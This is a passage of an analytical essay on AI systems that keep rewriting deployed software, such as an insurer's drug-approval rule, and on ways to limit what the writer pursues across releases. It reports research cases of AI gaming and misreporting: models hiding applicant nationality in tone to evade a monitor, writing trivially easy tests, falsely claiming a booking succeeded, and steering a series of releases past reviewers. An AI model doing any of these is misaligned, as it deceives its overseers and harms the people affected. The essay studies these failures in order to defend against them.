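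The derivation proves that releases *can* serve as an agent's actions, but not that any particular writer chooses them this way. A language model that receives one bug report and fixes one bug may never estimate anything like V(s'), even if engineers could describe its work in these terms. The sandbox test is still needed to find out whether a particular writer chooses releases as an agent would.

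### What a capable writer must know

A theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes it hard to argue, as a defender of the plan might, that a very good writer only edits code and doesn't need to understand the world its programs affect. The theorem concerns agents that do well under many *shifts*, meaning changes in how the world produces the facts that matter to the task. An agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible result. If its regret stays low across a large enough set of shifts, the agent must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes which things cause which and how strongly. The approximation improves as regret falls and is exact for a perfect agent.

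The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. A small example uses numbers from *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). An agent guesses whether a hidden value is 0 or 1 and scores a point if it is right. Under normal conditions the value is 0 with probability 0.7, but an observer doesn't know this probability. The observer tells the agent that conditions will be normal with probability w and that otherwise the value will be forced to 1. Guessing 0 scores 0.7w on average, and guessing 1 scores 1 − 0.7w, so a perfect agent switches its guess at w = 5/7. An observer who sees it switch there can work out the 0.7. The observer can then change another variable and repeat the procedure. In the example, this change lowers the probability of a 0 from 0.7 to 0.1, so the other variable must be one of the hidden value's causes.

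For a pipeline, the most important assumption is that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment. Diagnosing an illness can satisfy this assumption, but the objection is about releases that change the world to which later releases must respond. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the assumption. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the result without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their earlier, shorter paper required the agent to choose perfectly and to make only one kind of decision.

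The theorem also assumes that no single policy is best under every shift, since otherwise the agent would not need to adapt. The agent must also be told what has changed and then do well at once, without retraining. A writer that instead releases a bad program, reads the complaints and tries again may keep the software working for years without a causal model. An operator can therefore check whether the theorem is relevant by looking at the first release after each change. If the insurer tells the writer about a new drug and the first revised rule already allows for how doctors will respond, the writer probably has a model of the doctors.

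A related theorem concerns how far ahead an agent can pursue goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can carry out sequences of up to n subgoals. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Someone who only observes the agent's choices can recover an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

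where δ measures the agent's failures relative to the best possible agent. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and no avoidable failures, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the limit rises to just 0.14. Long-term competence therefore requires fairly accurate knowledge of the world even from an agent that often fails. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model at all, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover one from its choices.

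Their theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the world and that the world's probabilities never change. A pipeline exists because those probabilities do change, so the result applies at best to the periods between changes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the first assumption and extends the result to less general agents. Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

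All of these results are about the writer. A reviewer can read every release in full and learn very little about what the writer knows, because that knowledge determines which programs it writes but doesn't appear in them. The proofs suggest that a reviewer could instead give the writer a series of carefully chosen either-or tasks and infer its model from the answers.

### Engineering teams are agents too

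The causal definition is broad. The engineers who maintain a company's tax software would pass the sandbox test, because they would write different code if they learned that their program affected customers differently. The script that retrains a forum-prediction program every 13 weeks also counts as part of an agent, because Kenton and colleagues include training processes and the script would produce a different program if the measured errors were different. Since the definition includes ordinary maintenance, it is fair to ask why the label "agent" should worry anyone.

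A pipeline that passes the test, and so counts as an agent, is changing the world in one direction because of what its changes achieve, unlike the rock in the pipe. Whether that is dangerous depends on factors such as what the pipeline pursues and how many releases ahead it plans. Tax software, for example, has had agents behind it for decades, mostly without harm.

Still, the comparison with engineers is not enough to defend the plan of having AI write narrow software. Companies control their programmers partly by reading their code, but they also know who the programmers are, can ask them why they made a change, and can dismiss or sue them. The plan was attractive because people could trust the programs without trusting the AI that wrote them. If the AI is responsible for how the software adapts across a series of releases, people have to trust the AI after all, or else limit what it can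 pursue.

If people choose the goals and the changes, the adaptation is partly theirs. Suppose the insurer's medical director reads the spending reports, decides to require two failed treatments, and asks the writer to code that rule. The pipeline passes the test, but the director has done the adapting, and another model could replace the writer with little effect. If the director only picks from three drafts that the writer prepared with spending in mind, the writer does much more of the adapting.

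The formal method is poor at dividing responsibility like this. When Kenton and colleagues tried it on a person and a robot who wanted the same outcome, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers consider this an error and hope to correct it. The same error is likely in any well-run pipeline, where the writer and the reviewers are supposed to have the same goals. Replacing one component at a time is a cruder method, but it does not depend on the components having different goals.

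The result also depends on what the analysis includes. If a diagram leaves out a decision-maker but includes the things it directly controls, the method labels those things as the decisions. An assessor who models the insurer's rule, the doctors and the spending, but not the rule's writer, could therefore conclude that the rule itself is making the decisions.

### Two recent definitions of self-updating agents

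Some researchers explicitly call the update loop an agent. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that systems built on language models can keep up with a changing world only if an agent, which they call an *evolver*, manages the updates. In their example, a system calculates response times from a cloud platform's logs until somebody renames a field and the calculation fails. The evolver finds the cause, writes a small adapter for the new format, and installs it if it passes the tests. Their framework leaves the stored tools unchanged while the system works on a task, much as the safety property requires of a release.

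Under one proposed definition, *agentic evolution* has three conditions. The evolver, the AI that rewrites the software, must diagnose failures and choose changes that should improve later results. It must decide for itself when to update. Its changes must also be separate pieces that someone can check, such as tools and tests. A person or a set of automatic tests then accepts or rejects each change. The evolver can edit the tests, so an operator who relies on automatic tests should keep some of them out of its reach.

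A system could meet these conditions and still fail the causal test for the outcomes that matter most. The evolver in the example would presumably write the same adapter whatever people did with the response times. It is an agent with regard to getting the figures right, but that does not make it an agent with regard to their effects.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a security paper, sets a stricter condition on human involvement. It defines a *self-evolving agent* as one that changes its own components, including its tools, guided by some measure of success. The changes last from one session to the next, and the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step. People may still set general limits in advance. A pipeline can therefore meet the definition if it works within a *permitted range*, a set of changes approved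 in advance, but not if a person approves every release.

Applied to four kinds of pipeline, the definitions give different answers:

| Pipeline | Agent on the causal definition? | Agentic evolution? | Self-evolving agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People specify each change and the writer codes it | Yes, but people do most of the adapting | No | No |
| A script retrains the program on a fixed schedule | Yes, with regard to the error it measures | No | No |
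| The writer decides what to change and when, and a person approves each release | Yes, if it passes the sandbox test | Yes | No |
| The writer decides what to change and when, within a permitted range | Yes, if it passes the sandbox test | Yes | Yes |

The third row is closest to what most supporters of narrow software have in mind, and it is where the two 2026 definitions disagree. Lin, Deng and colleagues list Voyager, the Minecraft agent that writes its own skills, as a system that meets all three of their conditions. Constructability also has an AI make lasting additions to readable code to get better results, so under their definition it differs from Voyager mainly in that people approve the changes. That difference would disappear if the reviewers began approving every proposal unread, even if no one changed the software.

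## Limiting what the AI can pursue from one release to the next

Reviewers can read every release carefully and still approve a series they would have refused as a whole. Suppose the insurer's March release has doctors pick a code for the reason each earlier treatment failed, which looks like tidier record-keeping. The June release uses the codes to send simple claims down a faster queue. In September the writer proposes a full check of the records for two of the codes, where mistakes have been common. Those two codes are used mostly for patients with several illnesses, whose treatment costs the most. Many of these patients give up while they wait, so spending falls. Each release had an honest justification, but together they make the patients with the most expensive treatment wait, which no reviewer approved as a policy.

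Three features of the pipeline make this possible. The writer remembers earlier releases, so the June release can build on the March one. It gets credit for results in use, here lower spending, which favours changes whose benefits come later. And its releases shape the data that lead to the next one, since the codes exist only because the March release requested them. An operator can weaken all three, but doing so has drawbacks. Whether to accept them depends on how likely a writer is to pursue such an aim when nobody asked it to.

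### Drexler's case that no part of the system steers

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that narrow software need not become an acting agent when AI keeps rewriting it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task. Developing new services is one of those tasks.

He first distinguishes a program's development from its function. A translation program doesn't need the machinery for building translation programs. The system that builds them can also be a stable product, with the limited job of delivering one good translator. Engineers can test stable products at length before anyone uses them.

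Selecting for efficiency then keeps each component on its task. Developers choose components for quality and low cost, so any computing a component uses for something else counts against it. They would tend to reject a component that also worked towards a wider goal in favour of one that didn't.

Upgrades don't require a component that learns for itself either. Self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer, which trains the next version for the whole fleet and tests it before release. With N cars, the developer gathers experience N times as fast as it would with one. If it corrects each new kind of error promptly, the chance that any given car runs into that error is at most about 1/N. The system therefore improves even though no part of it has the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

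For the insurer, the argument from efficiency depends on what counts as off-task. If developers judge the writer by how well its code meets a specification, planting codes for later use is wasted effort and selection works against it, but if they judge it by spending, planting the codes is part of the job. Pooled experience also carries the effects of past releases, because the March release partly shaped the claims records behind the September one.

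Drexler warns that coupled services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he asks for further study of when that happens. His argument that human oversight need not slow development covers only basic research on algorithms and training methods, where people can set objectives and watch for trouble from outside the loop. He excludes applications that affect the world, which he writes will often need repeated development with extensive human involvement. A rule that decides who gets a diabetes drug is one of those applications, so an operator can't cite this argument to show that reviewing its releases will add no delay.

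### Whether competition leaves room for people and tools

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler several times and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

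Ngo expects companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's implementation of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems then merge into a single system that makes decisions and may have an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this is dangerous.

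Ngo also worries about whatever combines the services for new tasks. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans, so it couldn't be short-sighted the way a translator can. Drexler might reply that the overseer can itself consist of bounded services, but Ngo doubts that people can divide every task like that. While writing his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how several services would share it. A writer that has maintained the insurer's software for five years resembles Ngo's overseer, unless somebody deliberately splits its work into separate jobs.

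The essayist Gwern makes the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool AI* only informs people, who then act, whereas an *agent AI* acts by itself. If a person's part takes a share f of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/f times as fast. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of a trading system's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. As the AI improves, the person becomes more of a bottleneck. Gwern's example is chess played by teams of a person and a program. At first the person chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

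Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

The economic argument is strong for trading but weaker where outside events determine how often the software must change. An insurer that needs a new rule once a quarter gains almost nothing by saving two days of review. The argument about intelligence may be right, but it concerns performance, and people who choose narrow software have already decided to give up some performance for safety.

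Developments since then have partly supported Gwern. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the growing use of language-model agents in software development and research, and newer agents that improve their own tools and memories. But the programs that agents write have competed better than Gwern's argument would suggest, as Zhang and colleagues found with control programs that ran without a model. So far, competition seems compatible with keeping the agent that writes the software separate from the tool that runs, though most of the competitive pressure then falls on the people between them.

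### Experiments on hidden incentives

Even a capable AI rewriting software under commercial pressure might not try to steer later releases unless someone told it to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when a learning system starts to change its own future data to score better. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they warn that a small change in the training method can reveal it.

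Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. But defecting is half a point better than cooperating in any given round, so a learner that maximises only its present reward should defect. Defection is the *desired* behaviour in this test, because cooperation would mean that the learner was giving up reward now to improve its own later circumstances.

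Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its present reward, yet large populations often ended up cooperating. Shorter intervals made cooperation more likely because the outer loop selected more often.

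A second test, on prediction, produced the same pattern. The learner forecasts two random numbers that average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. With the outer loop, learners often forecast above 0.5, which worsened their current score but made later predictions easier.

A pipeline can therefore acquire a long-term aim without anybody giving one to the writer. An operator builds this kind of outer loop by trying several writers or sets of instructions and keeping whichever got the best results each month.

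This can also happen without selection. A standard method called Q-learning, run with no outer loop, still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. It usually repeated its last move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection. It therefore credited its present cooperation with rewards that its earlier cooperation had earned. A writer that compares the insurer's results across months with different rules could make the same mistake.

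Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the articles suited them. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system might pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The researchers designed the simulation to allow such changes. It shows that the outer loop increases them, but it doesn't show how common they are in real services.

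These tests evaluate learning algorithms. They are hard to apply to a finished language model because someone first has to tell the model what to aim for. The closest counterpart for language models is probably the work by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They collected approving and disapproving ratings from simulated users, trained the next version of a small safety-trained model on them, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket but the tool fails. Simulated users gave bad ratings to honest reports of the error, and the model learned to claim it had booked the ticket or to talk the user out of the trip.

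In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a reviewer who sampled a few dozen conversations would probably have noticed nothing. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model. Using a second model to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

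The model in these experiments gamed its ratings within a conversation but did not prepare conditions for later versions of itself. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the danger of rewarding a model for its results in use, but weaker evidence about whether a model would steer its own later releases.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Releases can also change the data they are used on, even when nothing in the pipeline pursues an aim. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that arise once it is in use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. Without stability, retraining on the data that arise from each version's use produces a different version.

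In the simplest case, the average outcome is

s + β × forecast

where s is the part that doesn't depend on the forecast and β is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the average outcome under the old one. If s = 10 and β = 0.5, forecasts that start at 0 go to 10, 15 and 17.5 and settle at 20. The final forecast is accurate, but half of the outcome exists only because of the forecast. A stable program can thus be one that has fulfilled its own prophecy. If β = 1.5, the forecasts go to 10, 25 and 47.5 and keep growing.

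Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a penalty on large forecasts can stop this growth. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining gives

new forecast = (s + β × old forecast) / (1 + δ)

and the forecasts settle whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With β = 1.5 and δ = 3, they go to 2.5, 3.4 and 3.8 and settle at 4. The cost is accuracy, because a forecast of 4 produces an outcome of 16. If the feedback is equally strong in every case, though, forecasts for different cases still come out in the right proportions, which may be enough to rank them.

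Hardt's model can also be used to measure the feedback. In the first example the forecast rose by 10 and then by 5, so β, the ratio of the two changes, is 0.5. An operator could estimate β from three successive versions of a retrained model if nothing else changed in the meantime. If the surroundings also drifted, the ratio would mix the two effects. Real feedback can also be less regular. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that when predictions strongly affect outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or may be infeasible to compute.

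### Rewarding a release only for meeting its specification

The most direct restriction is to judge each release against its specification and never by what happens afterwards. This removes the future term from the value equation, so the AI writing a release gains nothing from the release's later effects on the world.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related training method at Google DeepMind. An overseer scores each step partly by how useful it looks for the future, and training maximises only that step's score. In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

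Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality found none. When training treated the two steps separately, the model performed about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality no longer affected its decisions.

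In another experiment, which is even closer to a software pipeline, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. When the two steps were trained separately, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

The protection failed when the overseer judged the first step by its results. In a version of the loan experiment, the overseer passed each rewritten application to a separate, frozen model and scored that model's decision. The first model learned to signal to the frozen one. Handing the next release to a different AI therefore gives little protection if the first AI's reward still depends on the results.

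Under this restriction, the writer won't learn good strategies that its overseers can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder until it proved brilliant. People would also have to do more of the work. Somebody at the insurer would need to read the spending reports and change the specification, because the writer would have no reason to respond to spending. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers.

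Replacing human judgement with a trained overseer may also reduce performance. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and score twice. In results released with the original MONA work, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. With a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best learned overseer also prevented all cheating, but intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. Much of that loss may come from too little training, since Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original.

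Most operators don't train their writer, so for them the restriction means leaving spending targets out of the writer's instructions and ignoring live results when they choose between writers. These steps can't remove an aim the model already has from earlier training.

### Clearing the writer's memory

Memory can change what a model does even if its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past actions and their ratings, in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the company. A typical example is a service agent offering refunds nobody requested. Without the records, the models never chose such actions. The researchers wrote these records by hand, but they report similar results from simulated conversations.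 In a separate test, the share of harmful requests that a coding agent refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it accumulated notes from three rounds of ordinary programming work.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains the likely mechanism. An agent stores its highly rated episodes and looks up similar ones when it faces a new decision, so a tactic that worked in particular conditions can become a general habit. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, attributes the bias to a buildup of similar memories under skewed feedback rather than to isolated errors. Someone who checks the stored memories one at a time could therefore find each one harmless.

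An operator can start every release with a fresh copy of the writer and give it only the specification, the current code and a list of faults that someone else selected. This limits what carries over between releases, but comments and variable names in the code can still contain messages, and the insurer's treatment codes would stay in the claims records even if the new copy had no information about why doctors began to enter them. Past results also affect later releases if the operator keeps the best-performing writers, even when each writer starts afresh.

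The drawback is that the writer will repeat old mistakes and propose changes that reviewers have already refused. It also loses some of the pooled experience that Drexler counts as a major advantage of centralised development. People could recover part of that experience by keeping a list of known faults that leaves out ratings and spending figures.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different approach, called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment so that none stays long enough to benefit from its own preparations. In the two simple tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval. It did not work well in the more realistic news simulation. An insurer could similarly rotate writers among regions, but that result is a reason not to rely on it.

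### Letting someone else decide when to rewrite

An AI that chooses when to issue a release can wait for a favourable moment. It might hold back the September change until a fraud case has made reviewers want extra checks. Taking this choice away also removes one of the conditions that Lin, Lu and colleagues use to define agentic evolution.

The decision can instead follow a fixed schedule, or be made by a person or by a script that compares the program's errors with a limit set by the operator. The script needs data that the current release can't influence. If it uses live claims, the writer could produce a program that is likely to exceed the limit soon and be replaced. Claims from a region that still uses an older rule would be safer, but the operator would then have to maintain two versions.

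This restriction will sometimes delay a useful repair, because the AI that rewrites the software may be the first to notice a fault. It can still report the fault, but somebody else decides whether the report justifies a release, ideally after checking it against evidence that the AI didn't supply.

### Making persuasion worthless

Even a writer without memory or long-term rewards may benefit from persuading its reviewer. Drexler argues that an AI adviser that aims for results has a reason to get its advice accepted, by distorting the risks if necessary. To address this, he proposes optimising advice for the results it would have *if* the client accepted it.

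Suppose the writer can submit either of two proposals. The first is worth 10 if used and has a plain description, which gives it a 50% chance of approval. The second is worth only 7, but a flattering description raises its chance to 90%. A writer that aims for results compares

0.5 × 10 = 5 with 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

and submits the second. Under Drexler's rule it compares 10 with 7 and submits the first. The chance of approval has dropped out, so the flattering description earns nothing. Drexler also suggests that an adviser offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, since people's preferences often don't reduce to one score.

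The reward rule has two gaps. If "worth 10" includes what the release makes possible later, the writer can still steer outcomes through a series of releases, so the operator also has to restrict the reward to the specification. The chance of approval stops affecting the writer's choice only if approval reveals nothing else about the conditions. If reviewers accept a risky proposed rule only in quiet months, its results after approval will overstate how well it works, and the writer has a reason to word proposals so that they pass only in such months.

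To apply the rule, the operator must use a sandbox or archived claims to estimate the value of proposals that nobody used. The rule also removes the writer's incentive to explain itself well, because a clear explanation raises the chance of approval just as a misleading one does. Reviewers would have to require clear explanations separately.

Competition can undo these limits. Drexler warns that if developers succeed by attracting demand, the most appealing advice may prevail even when it is harmful. The same could happen within one company. If the insurer renews its contract with whichever writer has the highest approval rate, it again selects for persuasion, even if each writer's instructions follow Drexler's rule exactly.

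## Choosing the time between releases

Each release gives the writer another chance to respond to the effects of earlier ones, even if the operator has limited its memory and rewards. Monthly releases give it 12 chances a year, and daily releases give it 365. Longer intervals mean fewer chances, but drift makes each release perform worse the longer it stays in use.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a new release fits its surroundings perfectly, and the daily loss from drift then grows by k each day. An operator can estimate k by putting a price on the measured drift rate. Over an interval of τ days, the loss averages kτ/2 a day. If each release costs c, the total daily cost is

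c/τ + kτ/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

τ* = √(2c/k)

The cost c consists of w for writing the release and r for reviewing it. The figures below are invented for illustration, with k = 0.1:

| | Writing (w) | Review (r) | Best interval | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write and review | 100 | 10 | 47 days | 4.7 |
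| AI writes, people review | 1 | 10 | 15 days | 1.5 |
| AI writes, nobody reviews | 1 | 0 | 4.5 days | 0.45 |

Dropping review would save less than 5% of the daily cost when people write the software, but 70% when AI writes it. Once writing is cheap, review determines the time between releases and becomes the cost that managers most want to remove. Reviewers also get busier, because releases rise from about 8 a year to about 25. Some companies may already be seeing this. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, a vendor's analysis of its own telemetry, reports that median time in code review rose with AI use by 91% in the 2025 findings and by 441% in the 2026 findings.

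Under the formula, doubling the best interval raises the daily cost by only 25%. In the second row, releasing every 30 days instead of every 15 would raise it from 1.5 to 1.9. That is a small increase for an operator who wants more time between releases for safety reasons.

Computer engineers have used the same square-root formula since 1974 to decide how often a large machine should save its work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation, in which the time a save takes replaces c. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) replaces the fixed interval with a yes-or-no decision in each period, based on the cost of retraining and the loss from keeping an old model. This method suits drift that comes in jumps, provided someone other than the writer decides.

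### Faults that every check misses

The cost model so far leaves out faulty releases. Suppose each release independently has a 1% chance of carrying a fault that every check misses. The chance of at least one such fault in n releases is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Over a year, that is 11% with monthly releases, 41% with weekly releases and 97% with daily releases. For the three intervals in the table, the yearly chance is about 7%, 22% and 56%. The last figure is too low because dropping review would let more faults through.

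Software engineers often prefer frequent releases because each one is small. If a daily release contains a thirtieth of the changes in a monthly one, and a thirtieth of the risk, the yearly risk is about 11% either way. This reasoning works well for ordinary coding slips, which depend on how much code changes. It is weaker for deployment mistakes, which can happen even when the change is small. It fails if the AI writing the code is trying to get something past its reviewers, because every release gives it another attempt. Faults also may not be independent, because a blind spot shared by all the checks can let the same fault through in release after release.

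An operator can add missed faults to the cost model. If a missed fault costs F and happens with probability q, then

c = w + r + qF

With F = 10,000 and q = 1%, each release costs an extra 100. In the second row of the table, this raises c from 11 to 111 and the best interval from 15 days to 47. If dropping review raised q to 5%, c would be 501, the best interval would be 100 days, and the daily cost would be about 10 instead of 4.7. On these numbers, an operator who drops review should release less often, the opposite of what the table suggests.

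### Tests that stay valid over many releases

Automatic tests make mistakes too, and the risk of missing a bad release grows with the number of releases. If a test has a 5% chance of passing each bad release, it is more likely than not to pass at least one of 14 bad releases.

Even that 5% is hard to maintain. An ordinary statistical test assumes that the operator fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, operators watch the results come in and stop when the results look good enough. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates that changed 2% of the decisions they were supposed to leave alone, which was just enough to fail. When the operator recomputed an ordinary bound after every five cases, 33% of these updates passed instead of the intended 5%. With two tests designed to stay valid whenever the operator stops, 0.05% and 3.3%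 of the updates passed.

In their method, the developer declares which inputs an update is meant to affect before creating it, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. The old and new versions then process the same cases, and every changed decision outside the declared region counts as *leakage*. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If no decision outside the region changes, 451 cases are enough to certify at the 5% error level that leakage is at most 2%. A test built only for that 2% limit needs 172.

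The need for evidence can therefore set a minimum time between releases. If the insurer receives 30 claims a day outside the declared region, collecting 451 takes 15 days, unless it has archived claims that the writer has never seen. Usama and Qadir tested language models and found that leakage was common and hard to notice. One update for medical questions changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects but shifted accuracy on those subjects by only 1.1 points. Plain code should be easier to certify, because it always gives the same answer to the same case.

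Another problem is that drafts take so little effort that the writer can produce a hundred for each release, and a harmful one may pass the test by chance. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates that all took the same test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. In another simulation, the common rule of releasing an update unless a test detects harm released a harmful update 99.7% of the time in one setting, because noisy data made the harm hard to detect. Requiring evidence that any harm was within the tolerance reduced this to 2.6%. The paper's procedure keeps the old version when that evidence is missing.

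A pipeline with no planned end date also needs an error budget for its whole life. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that if every test has the same error level, the combined bound eventually exceeds one and guarantees nothing. At 5% per test, it reaches one after 20 tests. The remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. Under the schedule Usama and Qadir use, a lifetime budget of 5% allows 3.0% for the first release, 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth, and the total never exceeds 5%. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves that the evidence each test needs then grows only logarithmically, so a long series of increasingly strict tests remains practical.

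An error budget limits the chance of a wrong certificate, but correctly certified changes can still add up. If each release is allowed to leak up to 2%, the bound on total leakage reaches 100% after 50 releases. That takes just over four years with monthly releases and less than a year with weekly ones. In an experiment by Usama and Qadir, four ordinary updates in a row changed 19% of the decisions outside all the declared regions in one model and 41% in another. After four updates trained to preserve the old model's decisions, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%.

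Quality can also decline step by step while every release passes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. They simulated a diagnostic program with a tolerance of five percentage points. The updates alternated between making the program 2.5 points worse at recognising ill patients and 2.5 points worse at clearing healthy ones, and each made it 1.25 points better at the other task. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and twenty would lower them by 12.5. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let this happen. Comparing only with the first version did badly in another simulation, where it approved almost anything once the program had improved. The policies that worked compared each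 update with every earlier approved version.

Most of these guarantees assume that the cases come from a stable population, but the pipeline exists because of drift. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of change, the error rate rose to about 16%, compared with the intended 5%. Restarting the test on recent data lowered it to 6.5%. A test must therefore be long enough to collect evidence but short enough that conditions stay roughly the same.

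The statistics are even harder when an AI proposes its own changes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents a test of this kind for an AI agent that edits its own instructions and working limits. The paper calls the safety of the combined system unproven, because the agent's edits affect the data used to judge them. The live runs also left out the test because it took too long, much as the cost model would predict.

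### Why even free releases need an interval

If releases cost nothing at all, the formula puts the best interval at zero. A result about learning in a changing environment shows why that is wrong. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, consider someone who chooses an action in each of T periods and gets only noisy evidence of how good it was. The costs of the actions change over time, but the total change is at most V. Besbes and his co-authors take a learning method whose average cost approaches that of the best single action chosen in hindsight, however the costs change, and restart it every Δ periods. Compared with someone who knows the best action in every period, the total loss is at most about

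(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV

where G(Δ) is the method's loss over one stretch of Δ periods, compared with the best single action for that stretch. The first term is the cost of learning again after each restart, and the second is the cost of relying on old lessons. For a broad class of problems G(Δ) grows like √Δ, and the best interval is then roughly (T/V)^(2/3). With T = 1,000 and V = 8 that is 25 periods, and if the environment changes eight times as much it falls to about 6.

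This bound includes no penalty for restarting, so the interval comes entirely from the need to learn. A short stretch provides too little evidence to tell a better rule from a lucky one. An insurer that rewrote its rule every day would mostly be responding to noise, even if writing and review were free.

Besbes and colleagues also proved that, for this class of problems, no method can beat regular restarts by more than a constant factor. A learner that never restarts can do equally well if its step size suits the amount of change. These results suggest that a pipeline can start each release with a fresh copy of the writer without losing much performance. But the operator has to estimate V, and an estimate that is too low makes the stretches too long. If the total change grows in proportion to time, no method can bring the average loss to zero, so an operator facing steady drift should expect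 some permanent loss.

The comparison is with the best action for the conditions that actually arose, including any that earlier actions caused. A pipeline that had changed how doctors keep their records could therefore score very well on this measure.

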